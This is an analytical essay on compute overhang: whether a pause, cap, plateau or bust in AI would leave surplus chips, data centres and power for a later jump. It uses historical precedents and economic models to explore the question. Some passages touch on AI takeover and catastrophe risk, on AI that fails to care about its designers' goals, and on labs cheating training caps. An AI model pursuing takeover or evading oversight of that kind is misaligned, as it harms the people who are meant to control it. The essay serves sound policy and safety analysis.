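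When AI demand is strong, 40% seems a reasonable middle value. In a stall, chip makers would have less to spend on new designs, so 20% to 30% might be more realistic. The refilled site would then do 2.5 to 3.7 times as much computing. Even the 5.4-fold gain at 40% equals only about one year of the recent growth in training compute.

The lab would also have to buy the chips. At the prices bitcoin miners have been paying, filling the site with them would cost about $29 billion, compared with about $16 billion for the buildings and electrical equipment. An empty site could save a lab a few years of construction and at most about a third of the total cost.

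### Fibre, railways and canals

Gamers and phone buyers paid for chips that AI companies used later, but a surplus of AI data centres would come from the AI industry's own boom. The closest precedents are networks whose builders also overestimated demand.

Congress opened the American telephone market to more competition in 1996, and companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but many of these companies believed it was doubling every hundred days. By 2001 they had laid some 80 million miles of fibre in the United States, counting every strand separately. According to a widely quoted estimate from 2002, 2.7% of it was in use. By another estimate, as much as 85% was still unused, or "dark", in 2005.

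These figures overstate the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the fibre that goes into it, so a sensible company lays plenty of spare fibre while the road is open. Engineers also made each fibre carry more traffic by replacing the electronics at both ends. A channel that carried 10 billion bits a second around 2000 could carry 100 billion a decade or so later over the same fibre. Operators can refill an old data centre with new chips in much the same way.

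The people who paid for the fibre mostly did not benefit from it. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and investors later bought a majority of the reorganised company for $250 million. New owners with little debt could sell capacity cheaply. YouTube started in 2005, around the time Google was looking to buy dark fibre, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. Much of the fibre had thus been idle for five years or more before online video created demand for it.

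In *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?*, a US Federal Reserve note, Geng Li (2026) argues that such a surplus can form even when investors behave sensibly. In Li's model, a new technology can raise productivity by a factor A, but only after companies have installed enough new equipment to exploit it fully. Nobody knows A in advance. While there is too little equipment, more investment raises productivity, and investors learn only that the technology can use more equipment than they have installed. They discover how large A is when they install more than it can use and output falls short of what they expected.

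Investment speeds up during the boom if investors believed at the start that very large values of A were possible, because each success then raises the total gain they expect. Eventually they build too much. In one numerical example, this happens after nine years.

In the model, equipment never wears out, which is nearly true of fibre over a decade but clearly false of GPUs. Li also reports that American investment in equipment and intellectual property reached 11.5% of national output in 2000, at the end of the internet boom. It was slightly lower in early 2026, and AI accounted for a large part of the recent rise.

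Railways are a less clear precedent because companies usually kept running trains on lines that lost money. The American network doubled to about 70,000 miles in the eight years to 1873. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how railway companies borrowed heavily until they were offering more bonds than investors wanted. Many went bankrupt, as did a large New York bank, and a financial panic followed. Companies built more than 5,000 miles of track in 1872 but fewer than 2,000 in 1875. No good figure exists for how much of the network was surplus, but farmers and manufacturers kept using the lines, and by 1890 the network had more than doubled again.

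In the mid-1840s, Britain's Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of railway, but companies built only about two-thirds of it.

Canals fared worse. Li says they too had substantial overcapacity, and EconoFact notes that railways then made them redundant. Pennsylvania spent over $10 million on a chain of canals and short railways between Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, which opened in 1834. In 1857 it sold the whole system to a railway company for $7.5 million, and the new owner soon closed much of it. The canals were still usable, but shippers had a faster way to move their goods. A data hall built around one kind of rack could become useless in the same way, but a grid connection is unlikely to, because almost any industry can use electricity.

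### Loans, leases and half-built sites

The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by 75% in 2026. Data centres now cost more than these companies can pay for on their own, so the pace of building depends on how much lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn.

Borrowed money can keep a data-centre project going after enthusiasm for AI fades. A developer typically signs a tenant first and then borrows against the future rent. Once it has sold the bonds, it can pay the builders even if AI shares crash the next day. The lenders also want the building finished, because an unfinished one earns no rent. Contracts with utilities can also encourage completion. Under rules that Ohio's regulator approved in 2025, large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign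 up for, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. A company that has to pay anyway has a reason to finish its site or find someone else to use it.

A project that has not yet raised its money can stop within weeks, as railway construction did when companies could no longer sell their bonds. Some finished sites could also lose their tenants long before their debt is repaid. Investors put up about $27 billion in 2025 for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, mostly through bonds that run until 2049, but Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend it. Meta has promised to cover part of any loss in the site's value if it leaves, so the lenders depend on Meta's finances as well as on demand for the building.

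If an empty one-gigawatt site carried $13 billion of debt at the 7.75% that Core Scientific pays, the interest would be about $1 billion a year. Few developers could pay that for five years. The lenders would probably take over the site and sell it at a loss. The buyer, like the new owners of Global Crossing, could afford to wait much longer for a tenant.

But the buyer might sell the site's transformers and gas turbines rather than wait for demand to recover. While this equipment is scarce, a utility would pay well for units it could install within months. Without its transformers, the site would be of little use as a data centre.

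## Which kinds of slowdown would leave an overhang

Whether a data centre would stand empty during an AI slowdown depends on the cause. If customers stopped using AI, the owner might sell the electrical transformers. If governments only limited the size of training runs, the data centre would probably stay full, because people would still pay to use models that had already been trained. Much of the disagreement about overhang comes from people having different slowdowns in mind.

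### Would a pause cut demand for chips?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the view that pausing AI would backfire. People who hold that view often think researchers learn most about making AI safe by studying the most advanced models. They fear that AI progress would speed up so much after a pause that researchers would have less time to study those models than without one.

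The post's author, writing in August 2023, doubted that the rebound would be so fast. Progress needs hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, such as software tools and skilled teams. A pause would reduce demand for nearly all of these. Chip makers would spend less on new designs and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Some steps also have to happen in order, so a lab might take almost as long to work through the backlog after a pause as it would have taken without one. The author thought a sharp jump would be more likely if the pause held back only one input while the others kept growing.

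A commenter objected that Nvidia would keep releasing better chips during a pause. The author asked whether Nvidia's plans were independent of its expected sales, and what would happen if the pause lasted ten years. The commenter answered that a few AI labs were not the only buyers, since gamers had paid for the hardware in the first place and demand for running existing models would keep rising during a pause.

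They also disagreed about how to interpret the GPU shortage at the time. The author thought chip makers were cautious about expanding even in a boom, and would be more cautious still if their largest customers left. The commenter attributed the shortage to the time it takes to build factories and to Nvidia's near-monopoly, which gave the company a reason to sell fewer chips at higher prices. Chip makers have since dropped their caution and expanded enormously, but they did so because AI companies placed huge orders, which supports the author's broader point that investment follows demand.

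The commenter's point about games is much weaker now that data centres bring in about 93% of Nvidia's sales. The point about running existing models is stronger, because that work has become a large business. Another commenter drew an important distinction, suggesting that each side was right about a different kind of pause. If governments stopped all AI research, only hardware would improve much. The commenter guessed that about 90% of the overhang problem would remain if governments stopped only the largest training runs.

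### Four kinds of slowdown

| Cause of the stall | Chips | Data | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs, AI services still on sale | Companies keep buying chips to serve customers | Web grows slowly; labs keep ordering expert-written tasks | Construction continues |
| Technical plateau with healthy sales | Orders follow sales of AI services | Much the same, with more searching for new kinds of data | Construction continues, probably more slowly |
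| Commercial bust | Orders collapse; existing chips stay in place and get cheaper | Web and archives remain; orders for expert data stop | Unfunded projects stop; other users take some of the power |
| Agreement that also limits chip production | Stock stops growing and ages | Web and archives keep growing | Grids grow for other users; data centres need little more |

A cap on training runs would probably leave the largest overhang, because it would stop only chip purchases for frontier research. The five leading developers probably use less than half of the world's operating AI compute. If they all used 64% of their compute to make models more capable, as in Larsen and Dean's example, that research would account for less than a third of the world total. Other demand for chips would continue, and labs could use their research chips to serve customers until the cap ended.

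Larsen and Dean propose limiting such research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by one year. They doubt a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up more durable rules. If governments did not, the companies would have their chips ready when the limit ended.

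Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss instead. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan points out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so scored worse at predicting ordinary text. Such loopholes would weaken the cap, but they would also shrink the overhang, since progress made during a pause cannot arrive in a jump afterwards.

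In a technical plateau, larger training runs are still allowed but stop producing much better models. Companies keep selling the models they have. As rival models become more alike, competition would push prices down, so usage could grow faster than the money available for chips. Chips would still accumulate, though they might not suit whatever idea ended the plateau. Gaming chips happened to suit neural networks better than they suited rival methods. Chip makers now design for today's networks, and after ten more years, a very different method might run badly on their products.

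A bust would leave plenty of idle equipment but little money to use it. If slower chip progress gave 2.4 times as much compute per dollar after five years, a lab returning with half its old budget could afford only 1.2 times as much compute as before. AI Impacts notes that venture capital can leave a field quickly when investors lose faith, and might return quickly after a ban, while skilled people take longer to replace. After a bust, investors would probably want to see a striking result before they returned. Cheap second-hand chips would help a small group produce one, much as two $500 gaming cards did in 2012.

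An agreement that also limited chip production would stop most of the growth in hardware. Many AI chips last five to eight years, so after a long agreement the stock could be smaller than at the start. Negotiators would have to decide whether to limit gaming cards, but they would presumably exempt phones, and phone buyers would keep paying for better manufacturing processes. Once the agreement ended, designers could use those processes for AI chips, but designing and making the chips would take a year or more, and new factories take three to five years to build. One reader of the LessWrong post favoured limits on chip factories because nobody can make up a five-year delay to a factory as quickly as a delay in software.

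### The 32,000-fold estimate

The commenter who defended the overhang argument also put a number on the jump. During a three-year pause, Nvidia would bring out three new gaming cards, the RTX 5090, 6090 and 7090. The RTX 4090 ran AI models four times as fast as the 3090, so three more steps of that size would give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Better algorithms would give at least another 64. Labs would also become willing to spend twice as much on a training run every year, which adds a factor of 8:

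64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768

The first factor depends on a new card coming out every year. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in early 2025, so only one or two new cards come out in three years. The fourfold gain also looks too high for many AI tasks. The 4090 has the same amount of memory as the 3090 and reads it only about 8% faster, and memory speed often limits how fast a language model runs on a single card.

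Measured price-performance gives a hardware factor much smaller than 64. If price-performance improves by 30% a year, a dollar buys 2.2 times as much computing after three years. Even at 66% a year, the top of Epoch AI's latest range, it buys 4.6 times as much. Replacing 64 with 2.2 and keeping the other factors the same cuts the estimate to about 1,100.

The factor for algorithms is harder to check. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the combined reduction is about 44-fold over six years,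 or 6.7-fold over three.

| Factor over three years | Commenter's estimate | With measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 64 | 2.2 |
| Better data and algorithms | 64 | 6.7 |
| Larger budget | 8 | 1 to 8 |
| Total | about 32,000 | about 15 to 120 |

The budget factor depends on the kind of stall. It could conceivably be 8 under a cap, because companies still earn money from customers, but it might be below 1 after a bust.

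A 15-fold jump within months would still be large. But without a pause, training compute would have grown 125-fold in three years at its recent rate, and the same gains from data and algorithms would bring the total increase to more than 800-fold. On these figures, a lab would advance quickly after the pause but remain well behind where it would have been without one.

### Gan's models and who pays for the chips

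Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gets much more catching up from the assumption that installed compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does. In both of his models, the speed of research depends on how capable the lab's AI already is and on the square root of the compute used for research:

research speed = productivity of current models × √(research compute)

Gan assumes that a lab going at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Both figures are judgments rather than measurements, and come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Larsen and Dean write for.

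Now let the lab stop for 12 months at the start, while its compute grows, and then put the usual half of it back into research. It reaches the end only 5.2 months late, having won back more than half of the pause. Gan's formulas give the following results for slower growth if the full-speed path still takes 18 months. The last column is for a lab that instead follows its original path exactly a year late:

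| Compute doubles every | Delay at the end after a 12-month pause | Share of compute needed to follow the old path a year late |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.2 months | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 7.6 months | 25% |
| 24 months | 9.4 months | 35% |
| Never | 12 months | 50% |

Some of Gan's conclusions depend heavily on this growth. Gan finds that the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing during it, because the lab later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. If compute stood still during the pause and then grew as before, the same pause would raise the chance by about 0.7 points, because the lab would have spent an extra year with a slightly dangerous model.

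Slower growth would weaken other conclusions less. In Gan's preferred plan, the lab uses all its compute for safety research for a year, then returns to its old path and puts all the spare compute into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8% if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes. Slower growth would leave less spare compute during the second phase, but the year of safety research would still help.

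The companion paper is about a pause agreed between two rival countries, and its results depend more directly on chip supply. Gan supposes that one country is six months behind and might secretly resume. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen technology. After a year of growing compute it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more it must spend on monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If compute doubled every three months, that point would come after 10.9 months. These dates depend on costs and benefits that Gan chose for illustration.

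If the agreement also froze the stock of chips, the catch-up time would stop shrinking. Limits on chip production would therefore leave a smaller overhang and, in Gan's model, make a pause easier to sustain.

Gan lists the fixed growth of compute as a limitation and notes that pacing rules could change how much companies invest. He bases the six-month doubling on the compute used to train models, which has doubled about that often since the early 2010s, largely because labs spent more on training. With price-performance rising 30% a year, buyers would have to triple their spending every year for installed compute to quadruple every year. Starting from Nvidia's current data-centre sales of about $430 billion a year, spending would reach roughly $12 trillion in the third year and about the world's current annual output in the fifth.

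The difference between growing and steady spending is easy to calculate. If the stock of AI compute quadrupled in the year before the pause, three-quarters of it is less than a year old. Assuming no chips wear out, the stock then grows as follows:

| Spending on chips during the pause | Stock after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Triples every year (Gan's assumption) | 64 times | 1,024 times |
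| Stays at the last year's level | 4.9 times | 9.8 times |
| Halves, and chips improve by 19% a year | 2.6 times | 4.3 times |
| Stops | unchanged | unchanged |

The second row is a reasonable guess for a cap or a plateau, the third for a moderate bust, and the fourth for a strict limit on production. Gan's assumption is therefore what the LessWrong author and commenter were arguing about. It could hold for a year or two if AI services kept selling very well, but it would be badly wrong in a bust.

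### What happened to other technologies

There are few clear historical precedents for an overhang. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries. He was looking for a steady trend that paused because of something outside the technology, then quickly recovered to where the trend would have been because inputs had improved. He found no good example.

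The land speed record came closest to an overhang. It stalled for 24 years, then rose suddenly once drivers could get jet engines. Even then, it did not quite return to its old trend, and after two years it stalled again. Heninger adds that few people cared much about the record, and that the most expensive cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. With more money at stake, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

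He also considered Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, because industry in general became more efficient while alcohol was illegal. He could not find comparable prices from before and after, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap. This evidence is weak because the ban ended during the Great Depression.

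Heninger suggests that governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, American biologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference the next year replaced the moratorium with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. After a pause, AI companies might likewise have plenty of chips but not be free to use them as they wished.

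His other main explanation is that AI companies are the dominant buyers of the most advanced chips, so a ban on AI would slow progress in chips too, whereas the makers of racing cars bought hardly any jet engines. This is a good argument about a full ban or a bust. Under a cap on training runs, though, the effect on chips depends on the share of purchases that the cap prevents, which is probably less than a third.

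There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on the survey. Outside forces seldom stop a technology while its inputs keep improving, so several hundred graphs may contain only a handful of real tests. Readers also proposed a case that Heninger had missed. A 1922 treaty limited battleship construction, aircraft kept improving, and the United States built aircraft carriers quickly during the Second World War. Heninger checked and found a pattern like overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers, and the tonnage data were unreliable. The United States would also have built many ships once it was at war, even without the earlier pause.

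Heninger's survey excluded pauses with technical causes because he was interested in policy. One of these, optical cable, matches the expected pattern better than the land speed record does. Its performance stalled because the next generation needed three changes at once, then rose quickly back to the old trend once engineers had made all three. The stall in neural networks before 2012 was also mainly technical, and it ended when researchers began using hardware and photographs that other people had paid for. So the survey gives some reason to doubt a jump after a government ban, but much less reason to doubt one after a technical plateau.

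### How much depends on better methods

All these estimates matter less if progress comes mainly from better methods. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. About 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could perform 10^26 operations in three months. Chip makers had sold about 600 times as many H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

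A lab that already knew Anthropic's methods would therefore not need a large overhang to train a similar model. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that this undermines agreements that rely on counting chips, since a fairly small cluster that inspectors missed could be enough. A commenter points out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, not all of them, and the largest may have needed more.

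But researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, not just for the final training run, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. More chips can therefore speed up progress even if no single model uses many of them. The data that Patel and Han found so valuable also came partly from outside AI, though researchers had to learn how to collect and filter it.

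A cap on training runs would also affect which methods researchers could develop. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a method saves about a tenth of the compute at 10^20 operations and three-quarters of it at 10^25. Researchers confined to small runs might discard such a method or never notice it. If they did know about it, it would save a larger share of compute as soon as they could do larger runs, so the jump after a cap would be bigger than the jump from extra chips alone.

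This makes the four cases differ even more. Under a cap, researchers could keep collecting ideas and testing some of them on a small scale, so they would have both new methods and new chips when the cap ended. In a plateau, researchers would by definition be short of ideas, but companies could apply a good one across a large stock of chips within months. After a bust, companies would have laid off many of the people who might have found such an idea.

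### Whether overhang is a reason to hurry

Some people concerned about AI risk have also concluded that developers should advance as fast as possible. They argue that if the smartest models always needed a large part of the world's computers, nobody could suddenly run thousands of them, and society would have time to adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this reasoning in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a web supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI.

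They first argue that small improvements can have sudden effects. Humans evolved gradually from apes, but human civilisation arrived too fast for other animals to adapt. A model that needed much of the world's compute might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon let a thousand smarter models run on the same hardware. There may be a lot of room for such gains, since a person runs on about 100 watts and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million people's bodies. That comparison does not prove that engineers or AI models could close the efficiency gap quickly.

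Their second argument does not depend on a breakthrough. Training a model can take far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the lab has enough chips to run a great many copies. Each large training run therefore creates an overhang, and racing would not prevent it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. They call his argument an excuse. Building more hardware does conflict with the argument, since extra chips would enlarge any later overhang, but Altman's inconsistency doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

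Their main objection is that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI reliably care about what its designers want, and building such systems sooner does not solve that problem. A large overhang would not change this, but it could make a pause less useful if labs returned to dangerous levels so quickly that safety researchers lost more time at the end than they had gained. The LessWrong author thinks labs would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most, to cause such a loss. After a bust or a limit on production, labs would first have to raise money or order chips, which would probably take longer. After a cap, they could take chips back from customers almost at once and finish a large training run within a few months.
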